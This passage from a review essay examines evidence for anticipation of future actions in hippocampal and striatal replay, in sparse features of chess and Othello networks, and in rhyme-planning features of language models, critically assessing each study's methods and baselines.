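Neither method provides a ground truth, so the researchers also asked eight people to judge the bursts by eye. The majority judgement was "replay" for 24% of them. When the methods' thresholds were adjusted to select a similar share, each method agreed with the people, and with the other method, on about 70% of bursts. Chance agreement is higher here, about 64%, because the people and both methods reject most bursts. If two methods each select 24% of bursts and agree on 70%, only about 38% of the bursts one method selects are also selected by the other.

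Across all thresholds, the two methods did not differ significantly in how accurately they reproduced the human judgements (p = 0.14). This comparison should have favoured Bayesian decoding, since the people saw only the positions it had estimated. The HMM therefore seems to have detected replay about as well as the standard method on these recordings, though neither matched the human labels closely. Maboudi and colleagues suggest giving each burst a graded score instead of labelling it replay or non-replay.

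The HMM needs enough bursts to learn from. The researchers measured each model's quality by how much better it fitted new bursts than pooled time-swaps of them. Quality correlated strongly with the number of bursts in the session (R² = 0.96). They also report that better models detected replay more accurately, but this relationship was weak (R² = 0.17) and, with only 18 sessions, not significant at the usual 5% level.

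Box and colleagues criticise shuffle tests for relying on approximate p-values, and propose an HMM fitted to both the animal's spikes and its position. This links each state to a region of the maze during the fit, so the states don't have to be matched to places afterwards. The drawback is that position labels shape the states from the start, and the model can't identify a place that was missing from its training data.

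### Replay of a different maze

Missing places mattered in another set of recordings, in which a rat explored a new W-shaped maze and then a familiar one. Maboudi and colleagues fitted an HMM to the bursts from the familiar maze. They then removed the bursts that Bayesian decoding had identified as replay of that maze and refitted the model to the rest. The model's quality fell slowly, whereas the same procedure had greatly reduced it in most of the straight-track sessions. The remaining bursts therefore still contained orderly sequences.

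When the researchers instead removed the bursts that matched the neurons' firing in the new maze, quality fell quickly, so much of the remaining order had come from replay of the new maze, which the rat had just left. In two example bursts, decoding with the familiar maze's map gave positions that jumped about, while the HMM passed through a clear sequence of states. Decoding with the new maze's map showed a path through that maze. A researcher who had recordings from only the familiar maze and used Bayesian decoding would have dismissed both bursts as noise. The HMM would have shown that they were orderly, but not which place they represented.

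These bursts also show why congruence can't be equated with planning, because a path through the new maze can't be the rat's next route through the familiar one. The same limit applies to a recording the researchers made during sleep, after an animal had explored a box containing three objects. The bursts in that recording were significantly more orderly than pooled time-swaps, but nobody could say what the sequences represented.

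None of these analyses compared a burst with where the rat went next. The data best suited to that comparison came from eight sessions, recorded earlier by Pfeiffer and Foster, in which rats searched an open arena with 36 reward wells. Each day, one well was "home", and the rats alternated between returning there and searching for a reward at a random well. Pfeiffer and Foster had found that paths decoded from bursts, using a map of where each neuron fired, predicted behaviour. Maboudi and colleagues fitted 50-state HMMs to these bursts without the map. They showed that the states corresponded to places and that congruent bursts overlapped with those already identified as replay. They didn't test whether the states predicted the rat's next path.

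### Sequences in the striatum

Replay also occurs outside the hippocampus. In *Replay of procedural memory is independent of the hippocampus*, Thompson, Rollik and colleagues (2026) trained mice to poke their noses into five ports in a fixed order for water. During the task and sleep, they recorded neurons in the dorsolateral striatum, which the mice needed to learn and perform the task. Their main analysis covers 21 sessions from eight mice.

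They used PP-Seq, a *point-process* model, which works with the exact times of spikes instead of counts in bins. It treats each spike as either background firing or part of an occurrence of some type of sequence. In simplified form, the firing rate of neuron n at time t is

λₙ(t) = bₙ + Σₖ aₙₖ · N(t; τₖ + ωₖdₙₖ, σₙₖ²)

Here bₙ is the neuron's background rate, and k runs over the occurrences of all sequences. Occurrence k happens at time τₖ, and dₙₖ is the neuron's usual delay in that type of sequence. N is a bell-shaped curve of width σₙₖ, and aₙₖ sets its size. The factor ωₖ stretches or compresses the whole occurrence. If a neuron usually fires 400 ms into a sequence, it fires after 40 ms when ω is 0.1. The model can therefore detect the same sequence at very different speeds.

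For each session, the researchers fitted the model to 10–17 minutes of neural activity from a period when the mouse was busy with the task. Six types of sequence described the data best. The researchers then compared the sequences with video of the mouse. In every mouse, several types coincided with distinct phases of the task, and some others accompanied drinking or grooming. The model received no behavioural data, but behaviour influenced which recording period the researchers chose. They also picked the final settings by inspecting the output of the 20 best-scoring versions, so the analysis left some room for human judgement even though the method is called unsupervised.

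They then fixed the sequences and searched for them in sleep recordings. Replay events typically lasted 100–400 ms, and their speed ranged from more than five times slower than the waking sequence to 20 times faster. Replay ran forwards more often than backwards. Task-related sequences recurred more often than unrelated ones, and there was more replay in sleep after the task than before it.

Neurons fired in a similar order during replay and during the task (r = 0.63), but this match is partly circular. PP-Seq assigns a spike to a sequence partly because its timing fits the waking order, and the researchers also filtered the events by how they progressed through that order. In a better control, the researchers swapped the identities of the neurons in the sleep data, and the sequences disappeared. The order in which whole sequences occurred is also more convincing, because the formula doesn't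 make any one order more likely. When several sequences occurred close together, they followed the order of the task, forwards or backwards, more often than expected by chance.

### How PP-Seq compares with decoding

Thompson and colleagues compared PP-Seq with two Bayesian decoders, one that detects steady progress along a line and a newer one that allows irregular movement. They inserted 200 sequences into 600 seconds of scrambled activity so that the correct answers were known. PP-Seq found more of the sequences and made fewer mistakes than either decoder, and it was less affected by added noise and changes in speed.

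However, the inserted sequences were ones that PP-Seq had detected in the waking data, so the test contained none that it had missed. The researchers had also discarded sequences with unusually many or few spikes, or with many spikes from other sequences. The test shows that PP-Seq can recover these sequences under difficult conditions, but it's a poor guide to which method would find more replay in a real brain. The real recordings provide fairer evidence, since the newer decoder also detected most of the events that PP-Seq had found.

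Thompson and colleagues acknowledge that methods which don't start from a behavioural template may find sequences unrelated to the behaviour of interest. They suggest that such methods may work best for repetitive tasks like theirs. In these tasks, the same sequence occurs hundreds of times, so a researcher can see which movement it accompanies. Matching sequences to movements is much harder when an animal explores freely.

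The waking sequences also don't show anticipation. PP-Seq infers each occurrence from all its spikes, including later ones, so its labels have the same problem as smoothed hidden states. The fixed order of the ports makes the order of the sequences predictable, whether or not the striatum represents the next port in advance.

### Predicting the next day's performance

Thompson and colleagues did test whether replay predicted something about the future, but the lag was a day. For each sequence, they measured features of its replay, X, and changes in the mouse's performance on the corresponding part of the task the next day, Y. They then used canonical correlation analysis, which finds the weights a and b that maximise

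corr(aᵀX, bᵀY)

To account for this search, they compared the result with shuffled data and checked it on held-out data. One combination passed, which was forward replay involving neurons that had taken part consistently during the task. After this kind of replay, the mouse's movements tended to be faster and less variable the next day, with fewer errors. A higher rate of replay was not associated with improvement.

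This result concerns how well a mouse will perform a known routine, not which port it will choose next. It also needs a present-state baseline. If a movement was already becoming more reliable during training, the neurons involved might fire more consistently and performance might keep improving the next day, regardless of what happened during sleep. The analysis covered 23 sessions from ten mice and appears to treat several sequences from the same session as separate observations, which would make the evidence look stronger than it is.

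### States that precede actions

Other researchers have applied HMMs to activity just before a movement, where a link to the next action is easier to test. One motivation is to control prosthetic devices. Decoders can estimate an intended reach from activity during planning or around the time of the movement, but earlier researchers assumed that the decoder would be given the start and end of each phase. Kemere, Santhanam and colleagues (2008), in *Detecting Neural-State Transitions Using Hidden Markov Models for Motor Cortical Prostheses*, aimed to detect the transitions between phases from the activity.

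A state that marks the planning phase contains information about a future state if it indicates that a reach is coming. It doesn't necessarily indicate where the arm will go, since that requires activity that differs between targets. A researcher looking for a planning phase also already has a good idea of what structure to expect, so the task is closer to locating a known phase in time than to discovering an unknown plan.

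States in motor cortex can also describe the movement already under way. The review *Functional architecture of M1 cells encoding movement direction* reports that Kadmon Harpaz and colleagues fitted an HMM to recordings from a 100-electrode array. The states coincided with the acceleration and deceleration phases of a reach and differed by direction, with switches when the hand's speed reached a minimum or maximum. An acceleration state will usually predict a deceleration state, but only because every reach eventually slows down.

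In *Metastable attractors explain the variable timing of stable behavioral action sequences*, Recanatesi, Pereira-Obilinovic and colleagues (2022) studied actions that rats performed in a fixed order but with variable timing. A rat put its snout into a waiting port and heard a tone 0.4 seconds later. It could then wait for a second tone, which came after a random delay, and collect a large amount of water from a reward port, or leave early and collect a small amount. Either way, it performed the same three actions: entering the waiting port, leaving it, and entering the reward port.

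The researchers recorded between 6 and 20 neurons at a time in the secondary motor cortex, a region involved in planning movements, over 33 sessions. They fitted a separate HMM to each session and chose the number of states by cross-validation, which gave about ten on average. The states followed a consistent order from trial to trial, and particular states began before particular actions. States lasted 0.52 seconds on average, but the duration of a given state varied widely between trials.

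They also adapted two of Maboudi and colleagues' shuffles. When they reordered the time bins within each trial, the HMM found only one state. When they shifted each neuron's activity separately, it found about as many states as before, but identified them with lower confidence. The sequences therefore depended more on how each neuron's activity persisted over time than on which neurons fired together.

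This study has the most direct evidence about upcoming actions of those described here. With about ten states and three actions per session, it also had far fewer possible matches to search than a sparse dictionary would. But the fixed order of the actions makes a match less informative. A state that represents only "waiting in the port" will always come before leaving, because leaving is the only thing that can follow. The order of the states was also much the same whether the rat left early or waited for the second tone, so the order alone is a poor predictor of which it will do.

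The variable timing allows a stronger test. Suppose a rat leaves the port after two seconds on one trial and after five on another. If a state begins half a second before the rat leaves on both trials, it tracks the coming action rather than the time since the rat arrived. Trials on which the rat leaves early are best for this test because no second tone prompts it to go. On the other trials, a state that begins just before departure may be a response to the tone. The researcher should also use filtered state estimates, not smoothed ones.

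Recanatesi and colleagues explain the variable timing with a network model in which random fluctuations shared between neurons trigger the switch from one state to the next. If this is right, an observer who knows the current state can predict the next action much better than its timing, because the timing would depend partly on fluctuations that haven't happened yet, which no decoder could find in the current activity.

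### The dispute over what replay is for

According to Box and colleagues, most of the literature on the purpose of replay concerns the *consolidation hypothesis*, which holds that the hippocampus stores an experience as it happens and later, during replay, transmits it to the cortex for long-term storage. In support, they cite evidence that cortical neurons become active together with hippocampal replay, and experiments in which blocking *sharp-wave ripples* (brief, fast hippocampal oscillations that often accompany replay) slowed learning. But they noted in 2016 that nobody had shown that the hippocampus and cortex replay the same information at the same time.

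Thompson and colleagues support the idea that replay consolidates memories but dispute that the hippocampus has to direct it. After they destroyed most of the hippocampus, mice learned the port sequence as quickly as before. Recordings from three of these mice showed striatal replay with much the same features. In mice with an intact hippocampus, striatal replay was more frequent during ripples, but most of it happened at other times.

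Their evidence that striatal replay causes consolidation is less direct. Straight after training, they infused the striatum with a drug that blocks a receptor involved in learning, and mice in the early stages of training performed worse the next day. The drug would have affected more than replay, however, and the researchers say that proof will require disrupting replay selectively. That is difficult in the striatum, where they know of no signal like the ripple that shows when replay is happening.

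Other researchers think that replay also contributes to decisions. Their evidence includes *preplay*, in which a sequence appears before the behaviour it corresponds to, and Pfeiffer and Foster's finding that decoded paths predicted where rats would go. The task in that study shows why a strict baseline matters. After a rat found a reward at a random well, its next destination was home, so anybody who knew the rule could predict the destination without brain recordings. The rat's route is a better target because the rule doesn't determine it.

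The two sides may partly be describing different events. Widloski and Foster (2025), in *Replay without sharp wave ripples in a spatial memory task*, looked for replay in three rats without requiring a ripple or a burst of firing. They used 37 sessions of a similar task, with movable barriers, and decoded position from an average of 182 neurons per session. About 20% of the replays that occurred while rats consumed rewards had neither a ripple nor a burst. Some of these replays followed long, smooth paths through the arena, but on average they were shorter than the other replays.

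Replays without ripples or bursts were more common at random wells, where the rat was about to find its way home from memory, than at the home well. Widloski and Foster also say these replays occurred closer to the start of movement, but they give a p-value of 0.3 for that difference. They propose that ripples mark a subset of replays, linked to learning or new experience, for consolidation. Replays without ripples would then be good candidates for a role in planning, but this has not yet been tested.

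If so, an HMM trained only on bursts, like that of Maboudi and colleagues, would leave out some of the activity most relevant to upcoming actions. Experiments that block ripples would also leave this activity intact. Even when blocking ripples impairs performance, the cause may be hard to identify. Widloski and Foster cite evidence that blocking them disrupts both memory consolidation and retrieval, and a rat that can't retrieve a route from memory will also have trouble planning with it.

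The open-arena recordings would allow a more direct test with unsupervised states. A researcher could fit an HMM to activity from all the pauses, including those without bursts, and then match the states to places. The test would use trips that start at home, because on these the rat doesn't know where the next reward is and has to choose where to search first. If the last sequence of states before the rat leaves predicts the direction of its search better than its heading and previous searches do, the replay would contain information about the future beyond what the present situation and the rules of the task provide.

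## Sparse features in networks that play board games

Board games remove some of the obstacles that make replay hard to interpret, because researchers have a record of every position and move and can rerun the network from any position. But a feature in a game-playing network can match at least three kinds of future, and the evidence for them differs greatly.

| Kind of future | Example from chess | What a match shows |
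|---|---|---|
| Next move | The network is about to move its knight to g6 | The activity contains a choice that the network is about to output |
| Present threat | The opponent's queen could give checkmate on its next move | The network has calculated a fact about the pieces where they now stand |
| Later position | A pawn will capture the knight on g6, and a rook will then give checkmate from h4 | The activity concerns a position that the game hasn't reached |

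Chess players name each square by a letter for its column and a number for its row. In written moves, "x" marks a capture and "+" a check.

Only a match to a later position counts as multi-move anticipation. Later positions can't be perfectly separated from present threats, because a checkmate in two moves can also be found from the present position with enough calculation. In practice, a simple rule about where the pieces stand can find a threat, whereas finding a later position requires playing out moves and replies.

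### Factors in AlphaZero

An early unsupervised attempt used AlphaZero, a system that learned chess by playing against itself. At each layer, its network stores 256 non-negative numbers for every square of the board. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, applied *non-negative matrix factorisation*, which approximates the numbers for one square, z, as a weighted sum of fixed patterns:

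z ≈ ω₁f₁ + ω₂f₂ + … + ω₃₆f₃₆

The patterns f, called factors, are the same for every square and position, while the weights ω vary. Neither can be negative, so the factors cannot cancel each other out. The researchers used 10,000 positions to fit 36 factors to each of 20 layers, 720 in all. Because each layer's 36 factors summarised 256 numbers, a small signal about a plan could easily have been mixed into a larger signal.

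To interpret each factor, the researchers drew its weights on the board for 50 randomly chosen positions. Some factors marked the squares that the player's or the opponent's pieces could reach diagonally. In the first layer, these covered moves of at most three squares. Longer moves appeared only in later layers, because each step of the calculation passes information only between neighbouring squares. This increase in range happens while the network evaluates a single position, so it doesn't show the network looking further ahead in the game. A factor in the third layer showed how many of the opponent's pieces could move to each square. All these factors describe moves available on the present board.

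Another factor seemed to mark good moves for the player, such as the capture of an undefended queen. McGrath and colleagues suggest that this factor may help select the next move, but caution that only a quantitative test, ideally one that changes the input, could confirm such an interpretation. They couldn't explain most of the factors in later layers, where one would expect the results of longer calculations, possibly because they used the wrong number of factors or because the activity stored for a square didn't concern that square.

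### Contrasting preferred and inferior continuations

Another approach is to include information about later play in the fitting procedure. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for new chess concepts in AlphaZero and turned them into puzzles for four leading grandmasters. Some of these concepts were "dynamic", meaning they concerned a sequence of positions. One can find a dynamic concept by training a linear probe to separate positions on the best continuation from those on worse ones.

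Poupart (2024), in *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents*, extended this idea to a sparse autoencoder for Leela Chess Zero, an open-source system modelled on AlphaZero. The method has five steps:

1. From a starting position s₀, called the root, generate an "optimal" continuation and some suboptimal ones. Optimal here essentially means preferred by the network, since following the network's own move probabilities won more games than nearly all the other selection rules that Poupart tried.
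2. Run the network on a later position from each continuation, and join the resulting activity to the activity at the root: h⁺ = [h(s₀); h(sₜ⁺)] for the optimal continuation and h⁻ = [h(s₀); h(sₜ⁻)] for a suboptimal one.
3. Train an SAE on these joined vectors, with its features divided into a shared group, c, and a differing group, d.
4. Add a contrastive loss, Σ|c⁺ − c⁻| + Σ d⁺d⁻, to the usual loss.
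5. Also require the shared features to reconstruct the activity at the root, and require a linear classifier to identify the optimal continuation from the differing features.

The contrastive loss is zero if every shared feature has the same value on both continuations and no differing feature is active on both. Suppose White has castled before the root position. A shared feature for "White has castled" could have a value of 2 on both continuations without adding to the loss. A differing feature for "Black's rook is under attack" could have a value of 3 on one continuation and 0 on the other, also without adding to the loss. If its values were 3 and 2, it would add 6.

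This design can't show anticipation at the root, because the SAE's input also includes the network's activity on the later positions. A feature for an attacked rook may just describe the board that the network is evaluating at that point. Also, h(s₀) is identical in both members of a pair, so it can't distinguish the optimal continuation from the suboptimal one. To test anticipation, a researcher would have to give the SAE only h(s₀) and check whether its features predict which differing features become active later.

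The method isn't fully unsupervised either, since the optimal and suboptimal labels determine the pairs and also train the classifier. Even so, the features distinguished the two kinds of continuation poorly. Poupart measured this with a linear probe on new examples:

| Features given to the probe | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | 0.541 | 0.534 | 0.537 |
| Differing | 0.575 | 0.557 | 0.566 |
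| Both | 0.584 | 0.571 | 0.578 |

If the two kinds of example were equally common, a probe that always predicted "optimal" would have a precision of 0.50 and an F1 of 0.67, higher than any F1 in the table. The paper's text also contradicts the table, reporting that the probe did better with the shared features than with the differing ones. Training had only slight success in putting the distinction into the group designed for it if the table is right, and failed if the text is right.

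Poupart presents two hand-picked features, one apparently for the safety of pieces and the other for threats involving rooks. Both can describe the current board. Some other features responded mainly to one square regardless of the state of the game, or to one particular continuation, like entries in a lookup table. Poupart concludes that the interpretable features were linked to the network's plans, which seems too strong. The most relevant comparison would have been between a feature's activity on the root board and on the later board, and Poupart acknowledges doing little of this.

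### Moves and threats in Leela Chess Zero

The transcoders and sparse attention modules that Lin and colleagues trained on Leela Chess Zero don't take activity from later positions as input, so their features could in principle show anticipation. The version they studied, BT4, plays at grandmaster level without searching possible continuations. In a single pass, it solved 97.0% of 20,000 puzzles requiring checkmate in two moves and 70.7% of 5,000 requiring checkmate in five. It must therefore either calculate some consequences of later moves or recognise patterns that stand in for them.

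Each of the network's 15 layers received 16,384 transcoder features and as many attention features, about 490,000 in total across all layers. Lin and colleagues wrote explicit rules for 21 of these features and measured how well each feature's activity matched its rule. The table gives six examples, with layers numbered from 0 to 14.

| What the rule tests | Layer | Precision | Recall | Kind of future |
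|---|---|---|---|---|
| The square holds an opponent's knight | 0 | 100% | 100% | None |
| The square is the target of the network's preferred move | 14 | 99.2% | 78.7% | Next move |
| The opponent's queen threatens checkmate in one move on the square | 1 | 67.0% | 10.0% | Present threat |
| The player's queen or rook could give check from the square | 13 | 64.5% | 75.2% | Present threat |
| An opposing rook or queen could reach the square within two moves and give check, with at most two pieces in the way | 8 | 98.3% | 39.5% | Present threat |
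| The network rates the position above 0.8 for the player | 14 | 89.9% | 41.6% | Result of the game, as estimated by the network |

The target-square feature is the most accurate of the features tied to future states. Only one of the 64 squares is the target of the preferred move, so the feature's precision of 99.2% is about 63 times the base rate. But the feature comes from the last layer, so it identifies a move that the network has almost finished computing.

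The mate-threat feature is harder to judge because the paper doesn't give the base rate. Squares where the opponent threatens immediate checkmate must be rare, so a precision of 67.0% could be far above that rate. The feature misses nine out of ten such squares, but other features may cover them if splitting is the cause of the low recall. The feature appears in the network's second layer, which suggests that it detects a simple pattern of pieces more than it reflects a long calculation.

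The wording of the rules also affects what a match shows. The rule for checks "within two moves" counts only one piece's moves across the present board and ignores the other side's replies, so it doesn't test for looking ahead. The rule for the layer 13 feature tests only for check, which is far more common than checkmate, although Lin and colleagues interpret the feature as marking squares for checkmate. The rule for the value feature uses the network's own evaluation, so a good match doesn't show that the feature predicts who will win.

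Three chess players rated features from 1 to 5 without knowing whether they were transcoder features or single units. Transcoder features scored 4.15 for consistency and 2.25 for complexity, attention features 3.73 and 2.54, and single units 2.05 and 1.45. The dictionary features were therefore much easier to interpret than single units, but the players judged most of them fairly simple. They weren't asked whether a feature predicted anything.

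### Steering around a missed checkmate

In one position that Lin and colleagues examined in detail, White can give checkmate immediately by capturing a pawn on h7 with the queen (Qxh7+). The network gave this move a probability of only 28.8%, compared with 35.8% for the pawn capture fxg7+ and 26.1% for the queen capture Qxd7.

To find out what supported each move, they removed the active features one at a time and measured the change in the move's probability. They kept the 200 features with the largest effects, then linked pairs in which removing the earlier feature changed the later one by more than 10%. They call the resulting network of features a *reasoning pathway*. Guided by these pathways, they tested several interventions:

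| Intervention | Probability of Qxh7+ afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 28.8% |
| Stop three attention features from carrying information from White's bishop on d3 to h7 | 23.4% |
| Subtract those three features at twice their normal strength | 0.7% |
| Copy the feature for "defended by an opposing rook" onto h7 | 9.3% |
| Remove the feature that detects White's own pawn on g2 | 90.6% |
| Take the pawn on g2 off the board | 91.7% |

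The first three interventions make sense in chess terms. The checkmate works because the bishop supports the queen on h7 and Black's rook doesn't defend that square. Interfering with either piece of information makes the move less likely. But the drop to 0.7% is weaker evidence than it looks, because subtracting a feature at twice its strength reverses it instead of removing it.

The effect of the g2 pawn is more surprising, since the pawn plays no part in the checkmate. Lin and colleagues suggest that the pawn makes the network treat White's defence as stable and prefer a cautious move. Removing the pawn feature did weaken a later queen-exchange feature by 37%. But subtracting this later feature directly, at twice its strength, raised the probability of Qxh7+ by only 3.6 percentage points, while removing the pawn feature raised it by about 62. How the pawn feature produces most of its effect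 therefore remains unexplained.

The tendency to miss winning attacks probably extends beyond this position. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) studied another Leela network without using sparse features. It found that the network's middle layers often favoured the correct move, sometimes an immediate checkmate, but later layers replaced it with a safer one. Steering the network away from safe play recovered 71.7% of these lost solutions.

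Reasoning pathways also provide evidence about moves that the network evaluates but doesn't choose. When the network strongly favored one move, the pathways for its two most likely moves shared 1.6% of their features, compared with 8.4% when it had no clear favorite. In the cases with a clear favorite, removing a feature changed later features in the same pathway by 67.1% on average, but features in the other pathway by 1.8%. Lin and colleagues conclude that the network evaluates candidate moves in parallel. If so, features for the unplayed moves would count as false alarms, as features for abandoned plans do.

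These results concern the network's next move and what causes it. Since the checkmate in the detailed example takes only one move, none of the interventions tests whether a feature represents a later position.

### Networks that imitate people or follow simpler games

Features from other chess networks also mostly describe the current board. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, trained a cross-layer transcoder on the fourth and fifth of the eight layers in an early version of Maia-3, a network that predicts which moves human players will make. They annotated the first 20 features in each layer rather than choosing the clearest examples. Feature order is arbitrary, so this is close to a random sample.

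The researchers printed annotations for 38 features and described six of them as uninterpretable. Most of the others marked things like a pinned knight, a square that a bishop controls, or a king in danger on the back row. Some marked possible next moves, such as a square from which a knight could give check. The feature that came closest to representing a later position marked squares that an enemy pawn "is or will be" controlling, especially a pawn near promotion. But the researchers based these descriptions on the positions that activated each feature most strongly, and they call the interpretability results preliminary.

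Maia-3 would be a good network to search for plans because it receives the seven previous positions as well as the current one. Its activity could therefore contain information about the next move that the current board doesn't. Adding the previous positions to the input of a small version of the network raised its prediction accuracy from 54.0% to 55.4%. Human players do follow plans, but Monroe and colleagues think the history probably helps by revealing what kind of player is moving. A researcher would have to distinguish between these explanations before calling a feature a plan.

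*Playing Dumb* (2026) uses dictionaries of 16,384 features for the earlier network Maia-2. It calibrates them on 29 properties of the board, such as checks and open columns, and 64 indicators of where pieces stand. These targets can identify features useful for steering, but a feature that represents a later position would not be labeled.

There is even less reason to expect plans in an Othello network trained on games of random legal moves, as Karvonen and colleagues recognised. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, used a network trained on 20 million such games to detect illegal moves. They measured how far its activity moved from one turn to the next and compared the four steps beginning at a suspected violation with the four before it. This comparison gave a randomly chosen illegal move a higher score than a randomly chosen legal one about 68% of the time. Measuring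 the steps in SAE features instead raised this to about 75% for the best of eight SAE types. The score for each move uses activity from the following turns, so it can detect a violation only afterwards and can't predict one.

*Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning*, a thesis from the University of California, Los Angeles, tested whether explicit rules could describe the features of a network that predicts legal moves on a smaller, 6 × 6 board. Decision trees built from yes-or-no facts about the game described 58.1% of transcoder features in the first layer with an F1 above 0.99, but only 1.8% in the last layer. For SAE features, the share fell from 35.8% to 6.8%.

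This decline resembles McGrath and colleagues' difficulty with AlphaZero's later layers. Failing to find a rule that explains a feature from the current board is poor evidence that the feature concerns the future. The Othello network's later features were hard to describe even though it had no need to plan, since it only had to predict which moves were legal. Unexplained features in a strong chess network therefore may not represent long plans.

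### Hidden rules and features trained to predict actions

The shape-sorting agent studied by Tan and colleagues needs information that isn't on the current board, because it can find out which of the two rules applies only by trying a move and seeing whether the game accepts it.

The loss for their SAE, which they trained on the agent's activity, h, has an additional term:

L = ‖ĥ − h‖² + β Σᵢ zᵢ + 0.1 ‖ℓ̂ − ℓ‖²

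Here z contains the feature values, ℓ contains the agent's scores for its possible actions, and ℓ̂ is a linear prediction of those scores from z. Because of the last term, a match between a feature and the current action results partly from the training objective.

Some of the matches are even less informative because of the timing of the activity. The agent chooses an object's two coordinates first and then a bucket, and the researchers combined activity from all these steps. When the agent chooses a bucket, its input already includes the chosen object's coordinates, so a feature for the object's shape at that step describes a choice the agent has already made.

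In one episode, the agent put a triangle into bucket 2 while the features for "triangle" and "bucket 2" were active, and the game rejected the move. The agent then put a triangle into bucket 3, with the features for "triangle" and "bucket 3" active. The features matched each choice as the agent made it, so they concern the next move at most.

The same episode would allow a test over a longer lag. Because there are only two possible rules, the agent can infer from one rejection where every remaining shape belongs. A feature for the active rule could therefore predict which buckets the agent will use several moves later, for shapes it hasn't yet selected. Tan and colleagues report scores only for the current shape and bucket, though. Even if a rule feature predicted later choices, it might be a memory of the rejected move, just as a T-maze agent's activity may hold a memory of the cue.

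### The evidence for later positions

The only features here that the researchers tied to specific later moves come from a few further examples in Lin and colleagues' appendix. The clearest example is a checkmate in two moves that begins with Ng6+, a knight sacrifice that Black's h7 pawn can capture. The pathway for this move included a group of features for rook attacks on h4, the square from which White's rook would later give checkmate. An attention feature in the last layer carried information from h4 to g6, the knight's destination.

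This is better evidence than a correlation because Lin and colleagues built the pathway by removing features and measuring the effect on Ng6+. The features on h4 therefore seem to have helped the network choose the sacrifice, but it is less certain that they represented the later checkmate. A rook-attack feature might be active on h4 just because the rook can already go there, whatever happens to the knight. The researchers also interpreted the features after seeing the solution, chose from up to 200 influential features, and gave no precision or recall for the match to the later move.

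The other examples leave similar doubts. In one, the network moves a knight to defend h7 against a threatened checkmate, and attention features carry information about the defence back to the knight's target square. In another, it gives a check that also prevents the opponent from giving checkmate. Both responses concern what could happen after the next move, but the threats are already present on the board. In a more complicated position, Lin and colleagues suggest that the pathway for the sacrifice Ne5 takes into account a later queen check and a likely reply by Black, but they don't test each one separately.

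Sparse features have therefore shown multi-move anticipation in at most a handful of illustrated chess positions, and only one of these examples is reasonably convincing. None of these studies measures how reliably a feature predicts a later position across many games. The networks may still contain such information, since supervised studies of Leela and of Sokoban agents have found signs of it, and the dictionaries may have missed some of it. Lin and colleagues' modules explained more than 60% of the variance in every layer, but the attention modules did worst in the middle layers. Attention carries information between squares, so any link between a present move and a later one elsewhere on the board would have to pass through it.

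The mate-in-two puzzles would make a larger test possible. A researcher could choose candidate features on half of the puzzles that the network solves, then use the other half to check whether those features are strongest on the square of the later mating move. The test should compare that square with the others that the same piece can already reach. If the piece can reach five squares, including the correct one, in each of 1,000 puzzles, a feature unrelated to the checkmate should be strongest on the correct square in about 200 puzzles.

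The researcher could then change each position slightly so that Black's king has an escape square. The rook could still reach h4 and give check, but the sequence would no longer end in checkmate. A feature that represents the later checkmate should activate less strongly, while one that only marks where the rook can move should change little.

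## Sparse features for later words and for robot actions

In chess, the best-supported features concern a move that the network is about to output. Rhyming verse allows a longer gap between feature and output, because the first line of a couplet limits which words can end the second, and the model writes that ending several words later. Several groups have therefore searched language models for sparse features that represent the rhyming word in advance.

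### The rhyme test

A common test line is "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". A model writing the next line could pick a rhyme only when it reaches the end, or it could pick "rabbit" at the line break and write a line that leads there. If it picks early, features for "rabbit" should be active at the line break, and changing them there should change the ending. These features are better evidence of an early choice than a feature for the sound of "grab it", because the model has just read those words.

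Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, reported this pattern in Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic language model. With a cross-layer transcoder of 30 million features, they found features for both "rabbit" and "habit" active at the line break. The model normally ended the couplet with "like a starving rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, it ended with "a powerful habit", so the words before the rhyme changed too. They also suppressed the features for both words and injected one for "green", at one position in the prompt at a time. The ending changed only when they intervened at the line break.

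Jacopin notes that in a random sample of 25 poems, injecting a feature for a different word made the line end with that word in 70% of cases. If each poem counts once, the margin of error is about 18 percentage points, so the effect is large even at the low end. But Lindsey and colleagues found features for the planned word in only about half of their poems. They suggest that the transcoder missed some features or that the model doesn't always plan. Other researchers can't repeat the experiment because the model and the transcoder are proprietary.

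### Two ways to find the features

Lindsey and colleagues found their features by tracing back from a word that the model had written. The researcher calculates how much each earlier feature contributed to that word, directly or through other features. If a feature has activation a and decoder direction d, its direct effect on a later feature or output is

effect = a (d · g)

Here g is the gradient of the later quantity, which measures how much that quantity changes when the activity at the earlier feature's location changes. Hanna and Ameisen explain that these effects are exact only if the attention patterns and the layers' normalisation stay fixed. The method therefore misses features that work by changing which earlier words the model attends to.

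Tracing can find a feature that affects the word "rabbit" only indirectly, through several later layers. But the search starts from the word that the model eventually wrote, so the choice of features depends on that word, and a plan that the model abandoned may not appear. Some features will also have the largest effects whether or not the model planned, so the researcher must decide which of them represent a plan.

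The other way is to compare every feature's output direction with the vectors for the words in the model's vocabulary. This shows which words each feature promotes, without running the model on any text. Jacopin used this method because no tracing tools were available for his transcoders at the scale of a home computer. In one transcoder with 426,000 features, he found 287 that clearly promoted words from a rhyme group.

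This search favours features that make the model say a word immediately. It would miss a feature that represents "rabbit" in a form that later layers have to convert into the word. This makes a null result weaker evidence against planning.

Nainani and colleagues combine the two methods by first finding the features that explain the next word, then keeping those whose output directions promote a later word. Their search therefore also misses features that promote the later word only indirectly.

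### Rhyme features in open models

Hanna and Ameisen studied five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters (the numbers a network learns in training). They generated 985 first lines and had each model complete the couplets. The largest model rhymed about 60% of the time, or 80% if words that shared only a vowel sound also counted. They traced back from the rhyming word in up to 100 successful couplets per model.

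The traced features suggested that the larger models look up the rhyme near the end of the second line. There, "near end of line" features became active and directed attention back to the end of the first line, where features for the rhyming sound were already active. To test this, Hanna and Ameisen multiplied the "near end of line" features by five early in the second line. All but the smallest model then rhymed more than two words early on average. Some rhymed several times in one line, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray".

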